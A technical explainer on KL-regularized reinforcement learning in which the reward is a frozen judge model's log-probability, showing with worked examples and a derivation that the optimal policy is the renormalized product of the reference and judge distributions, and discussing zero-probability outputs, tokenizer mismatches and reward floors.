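# The product-of-experts target: KL-regularized training when the reward is another model's log-probability

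## Background: two language models, a reward and a penalty

The product-of-experts target is a probability distribution over texts, the best possible result of one way of training a language model. Developers train the model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. Here the reward is the log-probability that a second model, the judge, assigns to the output. A penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a third model, the reference, which is usually the policy's starting point. Training doesn't change the judge or the reference. When the penalty has weight one, the best policy is the product of the reference and judge distributions, rescaled to sum to one.

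### Probabilities over whole outputs

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. They give the usual way to get this distribution from next-token probabilities, which is to multiply the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, then multiply by the probability of a special stop token at the end. Suppose a model, prompted for the name of an animal, gives "blue" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "whale" 0.5 after "blue", and the stop token 0.9 after "blue whale". The complete output "blue whale" has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. Without the stop token, the product would be 0.1, the probability that the output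 begins with "blue whale", which includes longer outputs such as "blue whale calf".

A language model's next-token probabilities can sum to one at every step while the probabilities of its complete outputs sum to less than one, because some of the probability can go to outputs that never end. Du and colleagues give a toy example with two symbols, one of which can only be followed by itself once it appears. All the finite strings in this model have a total probability of one third, and the rest belongs to outputs that never end. Du and colleagues also prove that this cannot happen in models built on the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, so the probabilities of all complete outputs from such a model sum to one.

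The reference assigns probability p(y) to a complete output y, the judge assigns q(y), and the policy assigns π(y). All three probabilities depend on the prompt, which the notation omits.

The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Two hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each give an output probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Practitioners therefore work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits (McAllester, 2023, *Some Information Theory*). A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69 nats, and the two-hundred-token output has one of about −139 nats. A log-probability is never above zero, and each decrease of one nat divides the probability by about 2.72.

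Three more definitions are easiest to see on a very small example. Let the prompt ask for one primary color, and let the two frozen models have these probabilities:

| Output | Reference p | Judge q |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| blue | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| yellow | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The *support* of a model is the set of outputs it gives a probability above zero. Both models have the support {red, blue, yellow}, which does not include "green".

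*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log p(y) over outputs drawn from the model itself. The reference model's entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 1.04 nats, while a model that always answers "red" has zero entropy.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution departs from another. KL(π||p) is the average of log π(y) − log p(y) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference answers "red" with probability 0.5, a policy that always answers "red" has a divergence from it of log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69 nats.

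The order of the two arguments matters. KL(p||π) is infinite for the always-red policy, because the reference sometimes outputs "blue" and the policy never does. Training uses KL(π||p). Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes a simple estimate: the log-probability of an output sampled from the policy, minus the log-probability of the same output under the reference. Since all the samples come from the policy, the penalty falls on text that the policy generates and the reference rarely would. There is no separate penalty for dropping something that the reference would have generated.

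### The objective

Training then looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[log q(y)] − β · KL(π||p), with y drawn from π.

The first term is the expected reward. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and it equals one unless stated otherwise.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss the same objective with an arbitrary reward in place of log q(y). Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer, and then train the policy to score well on it without moving too far from where it started. Korbak and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several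 if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When the reward is log q(y), the highest-scoring output is the judge's most probable output.

On the color example the arithmetic runs as follows, with β = 1 and all figures in nats.

| Policy (red, blue, yellow) | Expected reward | KL(π‖p) | J(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reference (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | −1.33 | 0 | −1.33 |
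| Always "blue" (0, 1, 0) | −0.51 | 1.39 | −1.90 |
| Copy the judge (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | −0.95 | 0.30 | −1.25 |
| In between (0.33, 0.50, 0.17) | −1.06 | 0.14 | −1.20 |

Always answering "blue" earns the highest reward but has the lowest score once the penalty is subtracted. No policy scores higher than the one in the last row. Its probabilities are the products of the two models' probabilities (0.10, 0.15 and 0.05), scaled up to sum to one.

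Setting β = 1 is less arbitrary here than it would be with a learned reward model, whose score has no natural unit, leaving β as a number to tune. Here the reward is a log-probability, so it and the KL divergence are both measured in nats. With β = 1, an extra nat of divergence is worthwhile only if it brings at least a nat of reward.

Setting β = 1 is also far from common practice. Lambert reports that the first work on human feedback for language models adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen level, that later recipes mostly settled on a small constant (0.05 in one open-source codebase), and that several 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty. These values were used with other reward scales, so they do not show that β = 1 is too large. But results from ordinary training runs are weak evidence about a policy at β = 1, and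 a run with no penalty has no product target.

### Products of experts

The name "product of experts" comes from Geoffrey Hinton's work on combining models of images and other high-dimensional data. *Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) proposed multiplying several probability distributions over the same objects, then renormalizing by dividing by the sum of the products over all possible objects. Hinton called each distribution an expert. An expert needs to capture only one constraint, because an object that breaks another constraint will have low probability under some other expert, and so under the product. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) illustrates this with sentences, where one expert could enforce agreement of tenses and another agreement in number between subject and verb. Each expert gives a good deal of probability to sentences that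 are wrong in ways it does not cover, but the product is still good provided that the experts do this for different sentences.

Averaging the two distributions would instead give a mixture, in which an output is probable if either model makes it probable. Unlike a product, a mixture can't rule out an output that has nonzero probability under one of the models, or be sharper than the sharper of the two.

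Hinton also describes a way to sample from the product, though he warns that it is usually far too slow to use. Every expert generates an object independently, the results are thrown away unless they all match, and the process repeats. With the color models, both write "red" in 10% of attempts, "blue" in 15% and "yellow" in 5%. Among the matches, red, blue and yellow therefore occur in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1, as in the last row of the table above.

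Hinton points to an older, related method, the logarithmic opinion pool, which statisticians had used to merge the forecasts of several experts by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities (he cites a 1986 review by Genest and Zidek). He added a way to train the experts together, so that they learn to assign different probabilities to objects that never occur in the data. The judge and the reference, by contrast, are both finished before the policy's training begins, and nothing has pushed them to make different mistakes. Their combination is therefore closer to an opinion pool, except that the weights in Hinton's account of a pool sum to one, while the judge and the reference each have a weight of one.

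### Three log-probability rewards that look alike

Several training methods use the log-probability under a language model as a reward, but whether they lead to a product of two distributions depends on which text the model scores.

| Text that the model scores | What the model sees first | Sum of exp(reward) over everything the policy could write |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own output y | The prompt | Exactly 1 |
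| A verdict such as "yes" | The prompt, the output y and a question about it | Not fixed |
| A reference answer a* from a dataset | The prompt and the policy's reasoning z | Not fixed |

With β = 1, the best policy is proportional to p times the exponential of the reward, whatever the reward is. If the reward is log q(y), its exponential is q(y), a proper distribution over the same outputs as p. As the last column shows, neither of the other two rewards has this property.

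*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) uses two of these rewards to have a language model assess its own reasoning steps. One is the log-probability of the step the model has just generated. The other is the probability the model gives the token "Yes" when asked "Is this reasoning step correct?" The two can differ enormously. A judge can give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for each of a million acceptable limericks, because these probabilities need not sum to one across outputs. But its probabilities q(y) for the limericks themselves sum to at most one, so they average at most a millionth. Similarly, an unusual but correct proof may get a "yes" probability of 0.95 and a log-probability of −300 nats. Training on the log-probability of "yes" leads to a distribution proportional to p(y) times the probability of "yes" given y, which has the form of a Bayesian update,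 a prior times a likelihood.

The log-probability of a reference answer has had the most attention lately as a reward, in work on training models to reason. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) have the policy write a chain of reasoning z, then append the known answer a* from the dataset and use log π(a*|z) as the reward. The policy does not need to produce its own answer. *GeneralThinker* (2026) does much the same, but replaces the answer in the policy's response with the correct one before scoring.

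Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the log-probability reward on two models of three billion parameters, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. They used two sets of mathematics problems with short, checkable answers and two sets of tasks with long answers that no program can check. On the MATH benchmark, the Llama model trained on the log-probability reward solved 43.3% of problems when it took its most likely token at every step, compared with 42.7% after training on a right-or-wrong reward. When the model sampled its answers at random, it solved 34.7% with the log-probability reward and 41.4% with the right-or-wrong reward. On the tasks with long answers, the log-probability reward only matched ordinary supervised training, and the reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Using the probability itself as the reward, without the logarithm, failed on these tasks because the chance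 of reproducing a long answer exactly is practically zero.

This is decent evidence, on small models, that log-probabilities make a workable training signal, but it carries over poorly to a judge that scores the policy's own output. In the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the scored text is a fixed answer a*. The policy can raise its reward only by writing reasoning that makes a* more probable or by becoming better at predicting a*. The second is possible because the policy is also the scoring model, and part of each update amounts to supervised training on a*. A policy rewarded with log q(y) chooses the text y that the judge scores, so it can also raise its reward by choosing text that is easy to predict. The penalties differ too. The mathematics runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and the main runs on long answers used no KL penalty.

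The two rewards are nearly the same in code. Replacing a* with the answer the policy has just written turns a reference-answer reward into a reward for the policy's own output. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) expressly avoids this substitution because the score would then measure the model's consistency with its own prediction rather than its progress toward a verified answer. A separate, frozen judge removes the circularity but supplies no verified answer. The policy is then rewarded for agreeing with another model's predictions, so the reward is only as good as those predictions.

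## Why the best policy is the product of the two models

In the color example, the product of the two models' probabilities scored higher than the other three policies in the table. A few lines of algebra show that no policy can score higher. A second example, presented with the algebra, has four possible outputs, and each model gives one of them zero probability.

| Output | Reference p | Judge q | Product pq | Product target π* |
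|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.217 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.783 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | Z = 0.23 | 1 |

Dividing each product by Z = 0.23 gives the product target π*, which puts about 78% of its probability on B and the rest on A.

### The derivation

Both terms of the objective are averages over outputs drawn from the policy, so with β = 1 they merge into one:

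J(π) = E[log q(y)] − KL(π‖p)

= E[log q(y)] − E[log π(y) − log p(y)]

= E[log p(y) + log q(y) − log π(y)].

The two frozen models appear in the last line in the same way, so a developer who instead rewarded log p(y) and penalized divergence from q would be maximizing the same quantity. The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, so the objective also favors policies that spread their probability.

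The definition π*(y) = p(y)q(y)/Z means that log p(y) + log q(y) = log Z + log π*(y). Substituting this gives

J(π) = E[log Z + log π*(y) − log π(y)]

= log Z − KL(π‖π*).

The policy cannot change log Z, which depends only on the two frozen models. The divergence KL(π‖π*) is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. So the highest possible value of J is log Z, and only the product target π* reaches it.

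The argument relies on the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative, which has a short proof. For every positive number x, log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over the policy's outputs turns the left side into −KL(π‖π*). The right side becomes the total probability that π* gives to outputs the policy can write, minus one, which is at most zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that the optimum follows from this one fact by substitution and rearrangement, without calculus or convexity theory.

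In the four-output example, the expected reward of π* is 0.217 × log 0.1 + 0.783 × log 0.6 = −0.900. Its divergence from the reference is 0.217 × log(0.217/0.5) + 0.783 × log(0.783/0.3) = 0.569. The difference is −1.470 after rounding, which is log 0.23. Three other policies do worse, each by exactly its divergence from the target:

| Policy (A, B, C, D) | Expected reward | KL(π‖p) | J(π) | KL(π‖π*) |
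|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product target (0.217, 0.783, 0, 0) | −0.900 | 0.569 | −1.470 | 0 |
| Even split (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | −1.407 | 0.255 | −1.662 | 0.192 |
| Always B (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.511 | 1.204 | −1.715 | 0.245 |
| Reference without C (0.625, 0.375, 0, 0) | −1.631 | 0.223 | −1.854 | 0.384 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to −1.470.

Computing log p(y) + log q(y) − log π(y) for each output separately also shows why the even split can't be optimal. Under the even split, this net score is −2.30 for A and −1.02 for B, so moving some probability from A to B raises the average. As B becomes more probable, its net score falls and A's rises. Both equal −1.470 when the policy is the product target, and moving probability in either direction then can't raise the average.

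Because log Z is a constant, J can also be used to compare policies. A policy whose J is 0.1 nats higher than another's is 0.1 nats closer to the target. For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends reward minus KL penalty as a measure for comparing training methods. However, J gives only differences in distance. The distance itself requires Z, which is easy to compute for four outputs but infeasible to compute by direct summation over all possible texts.

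### What the proof assumes

The proof allows any probability distribution as the policy, but a real policy is a neural network of fixed size. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) covers this case. Within any restricted family of policies, the policy with the highest J also has the smallest KL(π‖π*). If the last three rows of the table were the only policies available, the best would be the even split, with a KL of 0.192 nats. It scores higher than "always B" even though B is by far the most probable output under the target.

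Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, point out that the objective determines the form of the optimum, so that form is the same whether developers train with PPO, GRPO or another algorithm. The result does not guarantee that any of these algorithms will reach the optimum. Each prompt has its own optimum and its own Z.

Z must be positive because the product is divided by it. Proofs for general rewards often guarantee this by assuming that the reward is bounded. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on flow-matching models (a type of generative model common in image generation), makes this assumption. The reward log q(y) is never above zero, but it has no lower bound, since it is minus infinity wherever q(y) = 0. If no output has positive probability under both models, Z is zero, every policy has a J of minus infinity, and there is no best policy.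 As Dymetman notes, an upper bound on the reward is enough to keep Z finite, even with infinitely many outputs. Here, the upper bound of zero means that Z can't exceed one.

The reward must be the full log q(y), the unscaled sum of the judge's token log-probabilities, including the one for the stop token. Adding the same constant to the reward of every output for a prompt shifts J equally for all policies, so the best policy stays the same. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens changes the best policy. The exponential of the reward is then the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and these means do not form a probability distribution over outputs. The optimum is still p times the exponential of the reward, rescaled, but it is no longer the product of p and q.

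Multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on the target as changing β. For any positive β, J/β = E[log q(y)^(1/β)] − KL(π‖p), so the same proof gives an optimum proportional to p(y) × q(y)^(1/β).

In the four-output example, β = 2 gives A and B probabilities of 0.405 and 0.595, while β = 0.5 gives 0.044 and 0.956. At β = 0.05, a typical value in training from human feedback, A's probability is below 10⁻¹⁵. As β approaches zero, the target concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward among those that the reference supports. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, explains this limit for rewards in general. The judge therefore shifts the reference much less at β = 1 than at the coefficients that developers commonly use.

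### The same algebra with other rewards

The general result, that the best policy is proportional to p(y) times exp(reward/β), is much older than language models. Dymetman traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The target depends closely on which log-probability is used as the reward.

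The closest published case uses a single model as both reference and judge. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that when the reward is the reference model's own log-probability for the whole output, the optimum is proportional to p(y) to the power 1 + 1/β. When β = 1, this power is 2, and the reference in the four-output example would become (0.658, 0.237, 0.105, 0), which is sharper but keeps the outputs in the same order.

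In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities on it. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is KL-regularized training with β = 1 and a reward of log q(y) − log p(y), where q is the teacher and p is the reference model. The exponential of that reward is q(y)/p(y), and multiplying it by p(y) leaves q(y), so the best policy is a copy of the teacher rather than a product of the two models. Developers who want the policy to imitate the judge therefore have to subtract the reference's log-probability from the reward. Otherwise, training favors text that is probable under both models.

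Yang and colleagues also vary the weight on this reward. At a weight of one half, the target is the rescaled geometric mean of the two models, which is a traditional logarithmic opinion pool with a weight of one half on each. On the four outputs, it gives A 0.345 and B 0.655. The order is the same as under the product, but the gap is smaller.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the identity to the choice of a single next token and calls the optimum a product of experts. Its reward is the difference between two models' log-probabilities, so one expert multiplies the reference's probabilities and the other divides them. The algebra is the same for tokens as for whole outputs, but multiplying at every token generally gives a different distribution over complete texts than multiplying the probabilities of whole outputs.

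### Reading the target as a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-regularized training this way, with the reference as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

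To make this precise, they introduce an event O whose probability, given the output y, is exp(reward). This works only if the reward is never positive, since a probability can't exceed one. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so O is the event that the text is inoffensive, and the posterior is the distribution of the reference's outputs given that they are inoffensive. The normalizing constant is the overall probability of O, and J(π) is a lower bound on its logarithm. Raising this bound, which statisticians call variational inference, brings the policy closer to the posterior.

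The reward log q(y) is never positive, so it meets the condition, and the likelihood is q(y). A filter could then accept each output y with probability q(y) and discard it otherwise. In the four-output example, 1,000 outputs from the reference include about 500 A's, 300 B's and 200 C's. The filter accepts 50 of the A's, 180 of the B's and none of the C's. Of the 230 that remain, 21.7% are A and 78.3% are B, the same proportions as under the product target.

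The Bayesian reading is therefore mathematically correct for any judge, but it is harder to say what acceptance means. In the example of inoffensive text, acceptance has a meaning apart from the formula, and one could check the model's probabilities against people's opinions. The judge here is a language model that learned to predict text, and nobody trained q(y) to be the probability that y is acceptable. Instead, q(y) is the probability that the judge writes y when asked for one output of its own. Accepting the reference's output only when the judge independently writes the same thing is the matching procedure that Hinton described for sampling from a product. The posterior is the distribution of the reference's output, given that the two outputs match.

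The difference affects which outputs the policy favors. Suppose B is an answer with six equally good wordings, and both models divide their probability for B evenly among them. Each wording then has a reference probability of 0.05 and a judge probability of 0.1. The six products add up to 0.03, compared with 0.05 for A, so the target now gives A a probability of 0.625. A probability of acceptability, like the probability of "yes" for each limerick, does not shrink when an answer can be worded in more ways. If the judge gave each wording of B a 0.6 probability of being acceptable, and A 0.1, the six products would add up to 0.18 and B would keep its probability of 0.78.

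The judge's probability q(y) can serve as a likelihood if it is proportional to the chance that y is acceptable. It can be tiny, because rescaling removes any factor common to all outputs. A judge trained on text in which every acceptable output appeared equally often would come close to meeting this condition. But in ordinary text, some acceptable phrases are far more common than others, so a judge trained on it will give a common phrase a much higher probability than an equally good rare one.

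Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the evidence more generally, as the assumption that the policy optimally trades off closeness to the prior against reward. Under that description, the reward determines what the evidence is. Bayes' rule then gives a way to combine the reward with the reference, but it doesn't establish whether the reward measures anything worth having.

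The choice of prior is also debatable. Staying close to the reference preserves some of the variety in its outputs, but a user who wants one good translation may not need it. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation and summarization. They reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a language model's most probable output is often poor. The second point is especially relevant here because, without the penalty, the policy would learn to produce only the judge's most probable output.

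According to Korbak and colleagues, a practical benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target from reaching it. Either step can fail on its own. A policy with a J close to log Z has nearly reached the product target, but its outputs may still be bad if the product favors bad text. More training would not help then, and the developer would have to change the judge, the reference or β.

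The Bayesian view helps little with that last choice. With a coefficient of one half, the acceptance probability is q(y)², as if two independent samples from the judge both had to match y, and this is as valid a likelihood as q(y). Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on such settings.

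## Outputs that either model rules out

The product p(y)q(y) is zero when either factor is zero, so the target excludes any output to which one model assigns zero probability, however probable it is under the other. In the four-output example, the target never produces C, which has probability 0.2 under the reference but zero under the judge, or D, which has probability 0.3 under the judge but zero under the reference. A fifth output, E, with zero probability under both models, would also be excluded.

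| Output | Reference p | Judge q | Effect on J if the policy ever writes it | Product target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Positive | Positive | Finite | Positive |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | Reward of minus infinity | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | Infinite KL penalty | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | Both | 0 |

An output that the policy never writes adds nothing to the expected reward or to the penalty, so the target avoids both infinities.

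### Infinite rewards and infinite penalties

The reward for C is log 0, which is minus infinity, so no value of β permits C. Raising β weakens the judge's influence, but zero to any positive power is still zero. As β grows without limit, the target approaches (0.625, 0.375, 0, 0), which is the reference with C removed. D has a finite reward of log 0.3 = −1.20, but its penalty includes −log p(D), which is infinite. Setting β to zero would drop the penalty and permit D.

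Sometimes a developer wants to rule out certain outputs, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse. They multiply the reference's probability for each text by zero if it contains a curse and by one if it doesn't, then rescale. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities. A judge that assigns some texts zero probability also rules them out, but it reweights the remaining texts too.

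The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, so it produces C in 20% of its samples and never produces D. Because C has a reward of minus infinity, the reference's J is also minus infinity. A batch of 16 samples has a 97% chance of containing at least one C, which makes the batch's average reward minus infinity.

At that point, a policy that writes C one time in five and a policy that writes it one time in a million both have a J of minus infinity, so making C rarer does not raise J. Distillation has the same problem. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, a 2026 paper, notes that its gradient formula for KL(student‖teacher) requires the teacher to give positive probability to everything the student can write, because otherwise the divergence is infinite.

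A very small probability causes much less trouble than a zero. If q(C) were 10⁻⁹, the reward for C would be −20.7 and the reference's J would be about −5.4. Training could then gradually lower C's probability toward its target of roughly one in a billion. If q(C) is exactly zero, discarding the infinite rewards keeps the arithmetic finite but does not train the policy to stop writing C, so it is better to block C in the policy as well.

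### When the supports do not overlap

If no output has nonzero probability under both models, Z is zero and there is no product target. This happens, for example, when the reference produces only French and the judge gives probability only to English. In Hinton's matching procedure, the two models would sample forever without a match. If the models share exactly one output, the target exists and puts all its probability on that output, even if it is an empty reply that each model produces once in a million samples.

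If neither model gives any output a probability of exactly zero, the product target always exists, but it can depend on very small probabilities. Suppose the reference gives X probability 0.999 and Y 0.001, while the judge gives X 0.0001 and Y 0.9999. The target is then 9% X and 91% Y. If the judge gave X 0.001 instead, the target would be an even split, so a change of less than 0.001 in the judge's probability moves the target by 41 percentage points.

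Such small probabilities may not be accurate. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats a neural language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, which the paper calls an idealization. If it is roughly right, much of the probability a model gives very unlikely words comes from smoothing, and a target that depends on that probability is noisy too.

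Such a target is also slow to reach. The policy in this example has to go from writing Y in one of every thousand samples to writing it in nine of every ten. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that when a student minimizes KL(student‖teacher), the direct signal for raising a token's probability vanishes as the student's probability for it approaches zero. The same algebra applies here, with whole outputs in place of tokens and π* in place of the teacher, because maximizing J means minimizing KL(π‖π*). The paper presents this as a limit on the speed of learning, and it does not change the optimum.

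### Where exact zeros come from

A language model on its own rarely assigns an output a probability of exactly zero. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite output. Training also discourages zeros. As Hewitt and colleagues explain, the loss on an observed word approaches infinity as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so a model achieves a lower loss by keeping a little probability on every word.

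Rounding can still turn a positive probability into zero. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, and the probability of a two-hundred-token output can be far below that. Code that multiplies the token probabilities before taking the logarithm would then return minus infinity, which is another reason to add log-probabilities instead. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) similarly switches to token-by-token scores because the probabilities of its passages of 40 or more tokens were very small.

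Most true zeros come from developers' choices. A developer may mask tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, for example to force valid JSON output. A length limit gives zero probability to every longer output. If the judge's limit is 500 tokens and the reference's is 1,000, every output between those lengths is in the same position as C.

Truncated sampling also gives some outputs zero probability. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 at the start of a document that begins with "Donald", so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 rules out every other continuation.

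Truncation is useful for generating text, but a judge should score outputs with its full softmax probabilities. Suppose the reference and the judge are identical, except that the judge's truncation removes tokens with a total probability of 2% at each step. A 200-token output sampled from the reference then has a 98% chance of containing at least one removed token, which would make its reward minus infinity.

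Sometimes a model's probabilities are available only for the K most probable tokens at each step, as with the teacher in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). Assigning zero probability to the other tokens makes the training loss unstable at high temperatures, so the developers match the total probability of the K tokens and their relative probabilities separately. A judge with missing probabilities is a harder problem, because the reward requires log q for whatever token the policy writes.

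### Scoring the same output

The product p(y)q(y) makes sense only if y is the same thing for both models, and the stop token is an easy place to get this wrong. In the earlier animal example, the judge gives "blue" probability 0.2 as the first token and "blue whale" probability 0.09 as a complete output. If the judge stops after "blue" only 1% of the time, the complete output "blue" has probability 0.002, so "blue whale" is 45 times as likely. If the code leaves out the stop token, the scores become 0.2 for "blue" and 0.1 for "blue whale", and "blue" appears to be twice as likely.

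Chat models mark the end of a turn with special tokens that differ between model families. If the judge receives the reference's end marker as ordinary text, it assigns that text a very low probability. The developer should replace the marker with the judge's own and include that in the score. The prompt also has to be in the judge's format.

A single space in the prompt can greatly lower the probability a model assigns to the text that follows. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-2 is prompted with "In the kingdom of the blind, the". GPT-2 assigned the next word, "one", a probability of 0.98. Adding a space to the end of the prompt reduced that probability to 5 × 10⁻⁷, although the complete text was the same. This would lower a reward of log q(y) by 14.5 nats. The probability falls because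 GPT-2 normally treats the space and "one" as a single token, so a prompt ending in a space leads to a token sequence that was rare in its training data.

### Judges with a different tokenizer

A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and different model families use different tokenizers. When the judge's tokenizer differs from the reference's, the judge can't score the policy's tokens, so it has to score the text they spell. Many token sequences can spell the same text, and the text's probability is the sum of their probabilities. Vieira and colleagues count 78 ways to build "Hello, world" from GPT-2's tokens, although the standard sequence accounts for most of the probability. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, so computing the exact sum quickly becomes impractical.

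Vieira and colleagues approximate the sum by working through the text one character at a time:

1. They keep a list of token sequences that match the text so far. The last token may run past the current character.
2. When a sequence is too short to cover the next character, they extend it with every token that matches. They drop sequences that conflict with the text.
3. They group sequences that differ only in a last token that runs past the current character, and keep the K most probable groups.
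4. At the end of the text, they take the sequences that end exactly there, multiply each one's probability by that of the stop token, and add the results.

This takes time proportional to the length of the text. On four models with one to fourteen billion parameters, the approximation improved little once K reached about eight. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models* (2024) also shows that a token-based model has an exact equivalent over bytes, the units computers use to store text. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues use byte-level conversion to multiply the probabilities of models with different tokenizers.

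Only the judge needs this conversion. The policy starts from the reference and shares its tokenizer, so the KL penalty can still be computed over tokens. The target probability of a token sequence is proportional to its reference probability times the judge's probability for the text it spells. Summing over all token sequences that spell the same text y gives a probability proportional to p(y)q(y). *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) instead translates the teacher's next-token probabilities into the student's vocabulary by matching bytes, and handles the stop token separately.

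A common shortcut is to score only the standard token sequence. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated that this changes the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, and by more for text with long, complex words. Vieira and colleagues found that including the other sequences significantly improved the fit to the text on all four of their models. When β = 1, even a 0.5% change can matter. For an output with a log-probability of −139 nats, it is 0.7 nats, which doubles the output's weight in the product. An error shared by all outputs would cancel, so the shortcut is safest when the outputs for a prompt are similar in length and vocabulary.

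### Putting a floor under the reward

Developers can avoid infinite rewards by replacing log q(y) with max(log q(y), log ε), where ε is a small positive number. The exponential of this reward is max(q(y), ε), so the target becomes proportional to p(y) × max(q(y), ε). On the four outputs, a larger ε moves the target toward the reference:

| Floor ε | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 0.783 | 0 | 0 |
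| 0.01 | 0.216 | 0.776 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |

With a floor of ε = 0.01, C's probability rises from zero to 0.9%, and the reference's J rises from minus infinity to −2.23. D stays at zero because the reference gives it zero probability and the floor changes only the judge's factor in the product.

A floor also removes the judge's distinctions between outputs that score below it. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which trains models to report how confident they are in their answers, uses a logarithmic reward with such a floor. According to the paper, the model can't learn to distinguish between confidence values below ε because they all earn the same reward.

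For long outputs, the floor can cancel the judge's influence entirely. Suppose the log-probabilities of all plausible outputs are near −150 nats and the floor is −50. The floor corresponds to an ε of only about 2 × 10⁻²², but every plausible output is below it, so they all get a reward of −50 and the target is the reference. Without the floor, the judge would weight an output at −140 nats about 500 million times as heavily as one at −160.

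How low the floor must be depends on Z. The judge-forbidden outputs add ε times their total reference probability to the new normalizing constant. In the example, they add 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, which is small compared with Z = 0.23. When Z is around e⁻¹⁵⁰, as it can be for long outputs, the floor has to be well below −150 nats to keep these outputs rare.

An alternative is to floor each token's log-probability before summing. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) uses a floor of −2 nats per token in a benchmark where models forecast how a mathematical text continues and a judge measures how much each forecast helps predict the true continuation. Without the floor, forecasts from GPT-5.4 nano made the true continuation less likely than extra context of the same length did. The ranking of the models was stable with the floor or other softened scores. Evidently, a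 few very improbable tokens can dominate an unfloored score.

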